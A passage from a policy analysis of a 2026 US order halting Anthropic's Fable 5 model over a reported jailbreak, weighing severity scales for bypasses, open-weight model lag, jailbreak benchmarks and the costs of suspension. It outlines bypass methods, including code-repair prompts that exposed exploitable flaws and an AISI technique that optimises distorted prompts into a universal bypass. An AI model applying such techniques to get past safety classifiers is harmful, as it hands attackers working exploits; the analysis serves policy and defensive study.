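Even a bypass that gave attackers all of Mythos's capabilities would lose its value as other models caught up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AISI had found a similar gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, with two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performing like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

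The two organisations' results allow a rough estimate of how long a bypass stays valuable, though neither was measuring bypasses. If the lag of six to seven months held, open-weight models would match Mythos 5 in about December 2026 or January 2027. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stay six to seven months behind the trend rather than the leader, they would reach Mythos Preview's level around the middle of 2027. On these estimates, a complete bypass of Fable in June 2026 would have given attackers an advantage for between six months and a year. A minor bypass like Amazon's may give them no advantage.

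An attacker would usually prefer an open-weight model to an equally capable bypassed Fable, because Anthropic monitors Fable for misuse and nobody can monitor or suspend a downloaded model. Some open models will help develop exploits without a bypass. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow this, and rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, one of the eight models that reproduced Amazon's demonstration. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so in mid-2026 a full bypass of Fable would still have added to what attackers could do.

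By late October, the extra capability that a bypass gave attackers had probably shrunk. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, which gave attackers time to use the exploits. A bypass that let Fable do the same work would have added much less in October than in June, at least for an attacker with $1,000 to spend.

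### When the baseline keeps rising

If officials judge a bypass only by how much capability it adds beyond the models already released, the total danger can grow without any single release or bypass counting as a large gain. Suppose the government acts only on gains of more than 5 percentage points, and a novice has a 5 per cent chance of completing a certain attack. Ten developers then release models in turn, each of which, once bypassed, raises the novice's chance by 4 points. The novice's chance is now 45 per cent, but the government has not acted because no single bypass exceeded the threshold.

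If two models are equally dangerous, each developer can also argue that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing because the other would still be available. The least careful company sets the standard for everyone, because releasing a capable model with weak safeguards lowers the measured gain from bypassing any rival model. Anthropic's policy has a version of this problem, since it relaxes the risk category of a vulnerability search as rival models improve.

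The usual reply is that an order against one model can remove only what that model adds to attackers' existing capabilities, because they will switch to equally capable models while those remain available. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that this happened in June, when Chinese attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models while Fable was unavailable. She gave no data, but her claim is plausible for tasks like those in Amazon's report, which GPT-5.5 could also do.

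The reply is a sound argument against suspending one model when others are equally capable, but it does not make the accumulated danger acceptable. If that danger is too high, the government has a reason to restrict every model of similar ability, although it could not recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The reply also fails when no other model is as capable. In June 2026, other models could match what Amazon had shown, but probably not Mythos 5's ability to write exploits.

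A fixed baseline would make a gradual rise in what attackers can do easier to notice. An independent body could freeze a list of tools, such as everything publicly available on 1 January 2026, and choose a set of attack tasks. Testers would then measure how often people with a given skill level and budget completed the tasks using each new model with its known bypasses. They would compare those results with the success rate using the frozen tools, however many similar models had come out since. The government would decide in advance how large a total increase to accept.

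AISI's tests, which it has run since 2023, come close to providing the tasks. In one of them, called Cooling Tower, an AI agent has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and no other model succeeded, according to the results that Epoch AI cites. If a second company now released a model that also succeeded three times out of ten, and attackers could already use Mythos Preview, the new model's gain over Mythos Preview would be zero. Its gain over the tools of January 2026 would be as large as Mythos Preview's.

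However, fixed baselines go out of date. AISI has had to keep building harder tests as models improved, and an exploit against the software of January 2026 is little use once most users have installed the patch. The testers would have to update the simulated targets as real defences improved, while keeping the attackers' list of tools the same. In time every new model would exceed the limit, and officials would again have to compare each one with its current rivals to tell whether suspending it would make a difference.

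## Scoring the severity of a bypass

In June the two sides argued mostly about capability gain. An official judging a bypass also needs to know how many tasks it unlocks, how much work it leaves to the attacker and how easily strangers could find it. Nobody had agreed on a way to combine these factors. Later that month, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the administration and the company were working on a framework to rate such flaws and guide possible government intervention. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It argued that developers also needed a scale because they had no common standard for which findings to fix first.

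The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has been a common standard in software security for nearly two decades. It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, so that vendors, customers and regulators can discuss it in the same terms. Anthropic cited CVSS as a precedent but conceded that software flaws are easier to find and patch than bypasses.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter post for security practitioners, argues that because nobody can eliminate jailbreaks, there is all the more need for a scale to rate how severe each one is. The post cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

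Scores for bypasses already existed, but they measured different things. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for bypasses, sets out a 0-to-10 score in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. A technique that works on every company's model therefore scores well with 0DIN, but Anthropic's rating can be lower when other models give the same output, because the attacker gains less from any one of them.

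### How the draft scale works

In early July Anthropic published a first draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a bypass on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
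|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, achieve the same result | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or types of attack one technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
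| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

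The capability gain score concerns hacking skill, and it is higher if a bypass's output helps even experts. The ease of weaponization score concerns skill in using language models. A long, unreliable series of prompts that produces an expert-grade exploit would therefore score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. If a bypassed model reports ten flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to identify those two, so Anthropic lowers the capability gain score.

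If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it.

Anthropic suggests three grounds for raising a bypass's severity level, and leaves room for others. The first is an output so severe that it alone requires a response, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The second is that the developer cannot block the bypass soon, because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model. The third is that the bypass becomes materially worse when an attacker combines it with others that are still open.

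Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks scores CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) scores CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

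Anthropic uses Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component, to show how a bypass's rating depends on the date. In two of its three examples, a bypassed model finds the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can. The gain is large, so the bypass counts as severe. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the bypass rates CJS-0.

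A basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself and does not fall once scanners can detect it, but a CJS level describes what a model adds on a given day, so it needs a date and it expires. In a case like Log4Shell, the CJS level could expire within days of the flaw's disclosure, as soon as scanners could detect the flaw.

The level falls to CJS-0 because an attacker no longer needs the model's help to exploit Log4Shell, which is relevant to an official deciding whether to halt the model. Anyone running an old, unpatched server is still exposed to the vulnerability. Because each bypass is scored against what attackers can already do without the model, and that baseline moves over time, danger can build up across successive models without any one bypass scoring high.

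### Scoring the June bypass

The scale did not exist on 12 June, but enough is now public to try it on Amazon's finding.

Capability gain matters most because of the stopping rule. If Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models, as Anthropic maintains, the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. If it gave them access to the full hacking ability of Mythos, as David Sacks believed, the finding would score at or near the top of the scale.

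Both readings need more evidence than the public has. A score of zero is a stronger claim than a low score. According to Mitchell, a bypass can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires. The CJS draft counts false alarms under capability gain, and Epoch AI thought the newer model probably raised fewer of them. Anthropic did not report how many wrong answers each model gave in its comparison. If Fable's list had far fewer, the gain was small but above zero.

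Sacks's reading depends on what the technique might have unlocked on harder software. Under the draft, assessors score how far a single successful bypass takes an attacker, which directs them to what the technique has already done. Officials feared that someone would extend the technique, but the scale has no axis for that possibility.

Even by Anthropic's account, the finding scores above zero on breadth, because the technique exposed several flaws and only a method limited to a single vulnerability scores zero. But Anthropic counted one borderline behaviour, and no public account shows the technique being used to write malware or move through a network. That suggests a low score, though it should be the maximum if Sacks was right.

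Anthropic's officials had told the government that the bypass was simple, which counts against the company on ease of weaponization because simpler methods score higher. But Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's repairs into test scripts, and a script that demonstrates a flaw needs further development to become a running attack, so a medium score seems fair.

Amazon's bypass qualifies for both the lowest and the highest discoverability score in the draft. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and Amazon reported its bypass privately. A technique gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and Amazon's consisted largely of asking the model to fix some code. The method did not stay secret either. Anthropic made it easier to find by describing it in outline on the night of the shutdown, in a statement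 meant to show that the bypass was trivial. By 16 June, Willison was quoting Katie Moussouris's defence of the prompts.

The bypass scores CJS-0 on Anthropic's account and close to CJS-4 on Sacks's. A small disagreement about the gain could also change the result a lot. The other three axes count toward the total only when the gain scores above zero, so moving it from zero to the lowest positive score brings in all three at once, and at least one of them could be high for this bypass.

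An official who thought the total too low could try to raise it. The UK AI Security Institute had a separate bypass of Fable open at the same time, which might support the ground about combinations. Moussouris's view that nobody could remove the ability without making Fable worse at repairing software would support the ground about bypasses with no quick fix. But Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks, which weakens that argument. The draft also leaves unclear whether anyone may raise a level once the stopping rule has set it at CJS-0.

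The public evidence is consistent with little or no capability gain. A shared scale would not have settled the June dispute by itself, but it would have focused both sides on whether Fable, with this technique, did anything the other models could not, which testers could check.

### The effect of adding the scores

Because assessors add the four scores, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. This is easier to defend than it first looks. Suppose the expected harm from a bypass is roughly a product:

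harm ≈ gain per attack × number of tasks × ease of use × share of attackers who can obtain it

Anthropic describes its levels as "logarithmic in spirit". If each axis score is a logarithm, adding the scores is the right way to combine them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The stopping rule also fits, because a product with a zero in it is zero. But the method works only if one point multiplies the harm by the same amount on every axis, which Anthropic has not shown.

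An invented case shows what can go wrong. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4.

| Bypass | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public prompt that helps novices slightly with common attacks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| A secret technique that gives experts working exploits of one serious type | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

If each point doubled the expected harm, the public prompt would be 32 times as dangerous as the secret technique (2⁵ = 32). A developer deciding what to fix first might accept that ranking, since thousands of people could use the prompt immediately. An official worried about a foreign intelligence service would probably reject it, because such a service has the specialists to use the secret technique and might find it independently.

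For a narrow bypass with one disastrous output, such as the hypothetical one that found Log4Shell, Anthropic's draft relies heavily on the power to raise the severity level. Such a bypass scores zero for breadth, and if it also takes months to discover and many retries to use, nearly all of its total score comes from capability gain. The ratings of the most dangerous narrow bypasses would then depend on someone's judgement, and the draft does not specify who makes that judgement.

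The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from explaining away a bad total afterwards, but the developer can still argue at the start that the capability gain is zero, which has a bigger effect. The rule also doesn't restrain an official who wants a higher level, since the grounds for raising one are open-ended.

### Who scores, and what follows from a score

The developer of the model in question supplies much of the evidence. In June, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and reported the results. It has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report security flaws, and it reviews the bypasses they submit. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, presents the CJS scale as the measure for those reports. According to the post,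 OpenAI's equivalent programme for ChatGPT did not yet accept bypasses.

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own flaws. Its author would prefer to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a security foundation that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The objection is sound, although the author has a stake in the matter as a founding member of that project.

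Anthropic has a partial reply, since its drafting partners include Amazon, whose researchers found the June bypass. Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards for independent testing. Government evaluators could then measure capability gain themselves instead of relying on the company's comparison. Government testing would help more than adding drafting partners, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Google sell access to its models.

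The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a bypass of Fable's separate classifiers for biology and chemistry has no CJS level. Some of the method would carry over, such as comparing the output with what people can already find. The ease of weaponization criterion would need rewriting, because the draft measures skill with language models, and someone trying to make a pathogen also needs a laboratory and the skill to work in one.

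A CJS level does not trigger any government action. Anthropic has said only how it will respond itself. It will begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms their severity, and a new team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of a bypass this severe is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. However, none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a bypass, so a technique could score the same before and after it is used to attack a power grid.

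The history of CVSS suggests that lawmakers should be wary of letting a severity level automatically trigger a suspension order. US federal agencies spent years setting repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score, which does not reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. In directive BOD 26-04, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced those deadlines with a decision framework that takes such facts into account. Security teams can also consult the separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

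Officials deciding whether to suspend a model would need similar facts. The developer holds some of them, such as records of how people have used a technique, and others depend on where the model is running. The same bypass is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems, and the CJS axes do not distinguish the two.

### Failure rates measure something else

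A CJS level rates one finding. In October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how often a set of known bypass techniques succeeds. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes shared tests of AI systems. The team took 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 categories of harm such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, and put them to eight open-weight models. They then reworked the same prompts using known bypass techniques and tested the models again. The main result is the resilience gap:

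resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers under attack

Across all the models, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points under attack, from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. The average rise for the three smallest models was about 21 points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust, but they may also have failed to understand the reworked prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like attacks. The automated judges also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

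A resilience gap is an average over many attempts, so it cannot show how bad the worst one was. A model with a gap of half a point might have one bypass that yields a working exploit for a bank's payment system, while much of a 20-point gap could come from defamatory text. The benchmark would also have missed Amazon's technique, because it covers only single prompts with text answers and has no separate category for hacking. The researchers worked through several steps on a body of code.

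Failure rates could still have helped officials in June judge whether Fable's safeguards failed more often than its rivals'. Officials had no common measurement for that comparison. The MLCommons method could supply one if it were extended to closed models and longer tasks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cybersecurity. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework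 before then.

The Forum keeps the four axes under slightly different names, scores each from 0 to 3, and groups them into severity and likelihood. It uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should reduce the problem with simple addition, because a public prompt that adds almost no capability could no longer get a high rating for ease and publicity alone.

The new discoverability scores also look more consistent. As Tom's Hardware describes them, a technique scores zero if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. An easy trick would no longer score zero just because the only person who had reported it was keeping it private. For breadth, a technique earns the top score if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Amazon's researchers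 found flaws and demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Those tasks are closely related, so their technique would probably not earn the top score.

The Forum says that a bypass scoring zero for capability gain can still be harmful, and that developers should handle such cases through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings. A score of three means the bypassed model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards. For Fable, that would be roughly the ability of Mythos 5, which Sacks said Amazon had unlocked. Amazon's finding would therefore score three on Sacks's account and zero on Anthropic's.

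## When a bypass justifies halting a model for everyone

Even an accurate severity rating cannot tell an official whether to switch a model off, because that also depends on what a halt would prevent and what it would cost. No official has published the full reasoning behind the June order, but the government's public statements fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. Fable 5 was safe to release only because of its safeguards.
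2. Researchers had shown a way past those safeguards.
3. Foreign adversaries could therefore reach dangerous hacking abilities.
4. They could do serious harm before Anthropic repaired the fault.
5. No milder step than a halt would have worked in time.

Anyone who accepts all five has a strong reason to halt the model, but not a conclusive one, because the argument leaves out the downsides of halting.

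### Testing the case for suspension

Anthropic largely accepts that Fable, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, depended on its safeguards. In the launch system card, Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But it argues that the classifiers were only one layer, backed by the model's own training and by staff who could search stored customer data for misuse, and that all the layers together made Fable about as risky as models already on the market. This is a good argument when an attacker needs many sessions, because each one gives staff another chance to notice the misuse. It is weaker when the attacker needs only one answer, because reviewing the records later can't undo the release of an exploit.

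Almost nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something it had first refused, whatever they call it. The government's case would be much stronger if several teams had done this independently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials. Nobody has published what those companies found, and they may have been passing on Amazon's result.

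The White House also asked the NSA to help review the finding. The agency answered that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). *The Anthropic episode*, by the legal scholar Christakis, cites New York Times reporting that the NSA took no part in the decision. The newspaper also reported that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the capabilities it described. The NSA's answer, as reported, is probably true of every frontier model. It would support an order against Fable in particular only if the agency had also judged how quickly or completely the guardrails would fail.

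The step from a bypass to dangerous abilities is the weakest in the argument. Other models reproduced what Amazon had obtained, so adversaries would have benefited from the bypass only if they could extend the technique. Less capable models could also produce dangerous output. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a Claude model less capable than Fable to "completely ransomware a machine".

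Whether that matters depends on what a government is trying to control. Hoefer (2026) separates two approaches in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model materially expands what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is enough reason to act, so Anthropic's comparison with other models is irrelevant. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks critics dismiss the capability-based view too easily, because a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread and may wait too long for proof that it is new. This approach would also be easier to run, since officials would not need to know what every other model can do.

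The worry about recall applies only partly to a hosted model. An attacker who uses Fable through Anthropic's servers never gets a copy of the model, and Anthropic can cut off the attacker's access. But Anthropic cannot recover what the attacker has already obtained, such as a working exploit or enough answers to help train a rival model.

If officials had applied a capability test evenly, they would also have had to act against GPT-5.5. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that controls grounded in national security would have covered the whole industry. An administration official had told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That answers the objection only if officials feared the capabilities behind Fable's safeguards rather than what Amazon had actually obtained.

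Fable returned 19 days after the order, repaired with what Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes as a single filter tuned to block one technique. The UK AI Security Institute had extended its own bypass of Fable in about two days, so a capable intelligence service would have had ample time to extend Amazon's bypass, if it could be extended at all.

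But officials can use this premise only if "repair" means blocking the reported technique and its close variants, which is roughly what Anthropic did. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were instead insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so a halt that lasted until Anthropic had them would have no foreseeable end.

The last premise is that nothing milder would have worked. The two sides dispute whether Anthropic refused a fix, but there were alternatives, such as a targeted patch or identity checks on users. The premise also depends on a halt being effective. R Street pointed out that nothing in Lutnick's order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. The order kept foreign adversaries from getting those answers only because Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

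None of the five premises supports suspending Mythos 5. Its vetted users already had it without the cybersecurity safeguards, so bypassing Fable's safeguards did not change who could use Mythos. The government needed a separate reason, and the reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos could have been one. Tom's Hardware notes that unauthorised outsiders had already accessed the restricted model in April, using information from a data breach.

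### A bypass as harm and as evidence

A narrow bypass can support a halt if people can do damage with it directly, for example by getting working ransomware from the model, or if it suggests that the safeguards are weak enough for someone to find a wider bypass. If other models could produce everything in Amazon's report, the bypass did almost no direct harm, and an official who wanted to halt Fable had to rely on it as evidence of weak safeguards.

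*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a UK AI Security Institute method by which an attacker can turn partial success into a broad bypass. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts. The safeguards block them all, so the attacker can't tell how close any came to getting through. The attacker then adds random distortions to the prompts until some versions get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. By repeatedly changing the attack text to raise the score while removing the distortions, the attacker ends up with text that gets undistorted harmful prompts through, often including prompts outside the original batch.

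In April, the institute found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5 within six hours. Davies, one of its researchers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team eventually found a universal bypass for every system it tested, although the time needed on some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

Officials therefore had good reason to expect that someone would eventually find a wider bypass of Fable. But they had that reason before Amazon's report, and what matters for the June decision is how much the report should have raised their estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that they had put the chance of attackers finding a universal bypass within two weeks at 20 per cent. Suppose also that testers report some narrow bypass in 99 per cent of models that are about to fail so badly, and in 95 per cent of models that are not. Then the news of a narrow bypass should raise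 the estimate only to about 21 per cent:

(0.20 × 0.99) ÷ (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

A less common kind of finding would be more informative. If testers found it in 60 per cent of the models about to fail and 20 per cent of the others, the estimate should rise to about 43 per cent. An official should therefore pay less attention to the existence of a bypass than to how long it took to find, how far past the safety margin it went and whether it worked on harder tasks. Amazon's finding was worrying because it was quick and simple, but no public account shows the technique working on difficult tasks.

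The British institute's own bypass of Fable, which its testers had already extended, was better evidence of a general weakness. Anthropic had disclosed it in the launch system card on 9 June, so if officials were mainly worried about wider bypasses, they had grounds to object three days before they acted.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 suggests that a proven universal bypass does not always keep a model off the market. The security firm Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for the model, reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity bypasses in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks and released the model, although the institute expected further testing to find more like them.

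### Weighing a halt against its cost

An official can combine these considerations in a simple rule. A halt is worth its cost when

p × H × r > C

Here p is the chance that, if the model stayed online during the halt period, attackers would use it to do harm they could not do with other tools. H is the size of that harm. C is the loss the halt would cause beyond what the best milder measure would cause. The share of the harm that a halt would prevent, minus the share that the milder measure would prevent, is r. If a halt would prevent 90 per cent of the harm and a quick patch 10 per cent, r is 0.8.

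A hypothetical halt that lasts 14 days and costs $20 million a day has a total cost, C, of $280 million. If r is 0.8, a harm of $1 billion justifies the halt only if its probability is above 35 per cent, because 280 ÷ (1,000 × 0.8) = 0.35. For a harm of $100 billion, the threshold is 0.35 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result if the patch is nearly as good as the halt.

| Size of the added harm | Chance needed if r = 0.8 | Chance needed if r = 0.1 |
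|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 35% | No probability is high enough |
| $10 billion | 3.5% | 28% |
| $100 billion | 0.35% | 2.8% |

In practice, officials would face a range of possible harms, and the rarest and largest can alone determine whether a halt is justified. Suppose they see a 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion attack and a 0.5 per cent chance of a $100 billion one. With r at 0.8, the halt prevents an expected $16 million of harm from the smaller attack and $400 million from the larger. The total, $416 million, exceeds the cost of the halt. If the chance of the larger attack is 0.1 per cent, the total falls to $96 million and the halt is not worth its cost. The decision therefore depends on whether that chance is 0.5 or 0.1 per cent, and nobody in June had a test that could distinguish the two.

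The rule is still useful because officials who apply it have to state how likely they think an attack is. A constant 0.35 per cent chance each fortnight adds up to about 9 per cent over a year. An official should use the 0.35 per cent figure only if they would also tell Congress that Fable, left online, had about a 9 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion attack within a year.

The rule can also mislead, since anyone can justify any halt by imagining a large enough disaster. An attack that would cause $1 trillion in damage would justify the same halt if its probability were about one in 2,900. One safeguard is to require officials to describe how the disaster would happen, including who would attack what and which steps Fable would supply that other models could not.

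Officials should also consider the disasters a halt could allow, since it would take away a tool that defenders might have used to find a critical flaw in time. If losing the tool added a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 billion attack, C would rise by $100 million, and the probability of a $100 billion harm needed to justify the halt would rise from 0.35 to 0.475 per cent.

### Whether the same standard would stop every release

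On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose 50 independent teams test a new model and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a narrow bypass. The chance that at least one team finds one is about 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If each team's chance were only 2 per cent, it would still be about 64 per cent.

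Real teams copy each other's methods, so their results are less independent and the chance that at least one finds a bypass is lower. If all 50 tried exactly the same things, that chance would be only 10 per cent. But 10 per cent per team is probably far too low. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the bounty programme 0DIN ran its catalogue of known bypasses against Fable on the model's first day and that 11 worked, compared with 91 against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. Hall wrongly traces the June order to a different, widely shared bypass, and does not say how harmful the 11 results were. 0DIN also sells testing tools, so it benefits if models seem easy to break. Still, if one team found 11 bypasses in a day using old methods, some team will find a narrow bypass in almost any model.

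Letting models back online once their developers had repaired them would not help much. If testers found a new bypass after every ten days online and each repair took 18 days, about as long as the controls on Fable lasted, a model would be available only 36 per cent of the time.

Anthropic is right that a government cannot sensibly suspend a model for every narrow bypass, but that does not show that the government did so. Sacks believed that the bypass gave access to everything Mythos could do, and the official who spoke to Axios wanted government scrutiny only for models at or above the Mythos level. A rule limited to such models, and to bypasses that provide a real capability gain, would not affect most releases.

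The claim also does not show that the public should tolerate frequent bypasses. If every model above a certain level of hacking skill had a bypass that gave strangers a weapon, it might be right that no company should offer such a model to the public yet. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April.

### What the halt cost defenders, allies and customers

Alex Stamos organised the open letter against the order, and its signatories included security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The signatories argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security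 research". Security experts also feared that, to avoid the same punishment, AI companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on.

Katie Moussouris had seen something similar in 2013, when the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list. She wrote for Luta Security that the wording was so broad it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She spent years on the US expert group that eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

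The signatories' expertise is strong evidence of what defenders need but weaker evidence about the bypass, since, according to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's paper. Losing Fable may also have hurt security teams less than the letter implied, because Opus 4.8, which already handled the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged, stayed online throughout. Defenders lost more when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, which the Glasswing partners were using without those limits. The fear that companies would remove defensive abilities partly came true with Anthropic's stricter new classifier, but Fable 5.1 reversed much of that in September.

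Allied governments lost access without warning. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO also lost access to Mythos, and Anthropic had been discussing access for the European Union's cybersecurity agency only days earlier. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

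In France, the shutdown drew similar reactions from the far right and the far left. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called it a reminder that AI is a matter of national sovereignty, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, counts the Dutch politician Geert Wilders among those making similar calls. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, urges European states to make control over their digital dependencies a priority. Researchers quoted by The Decoder disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted it to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought it could not compete and would do better to secure access through contracts and credible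 trade threats.

Christakis rejects the idea that the US government was targeting Europe, since it first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. He still thinks nationality was a strange way to screen for danger. Lutnick's order applied to a French or British specialist protecting a hospital but not to an American criminal. This damage to trust belongs in C, and unlike lost working hours, it did not end when Fable came back. Much of it came from the lack of notice, so a better-prepared halt would have done less damage.

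Businesses that resell or build on the models had to react at once. Vercel, which hosts web applications and gives customers access to AI models, suspended Fable for all users and said it did not know "if or when" access would return (quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*). Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Fortune (2026) that many decision-makers now saw digital sovereignty as a question of business continuity.

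But Fable had been public for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it heavily. The same order a year later would have harmed its users far more, so officials who are going to act have a reason to act early. They should also distinguish Anthropic's losses from society's. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and had recently been valued at $965 billion, and Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. But when a customer moves from Fable to a rival's model that works almost as well, the rival gains most of what Anthropic loses.

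### Stopping first and reviewing later

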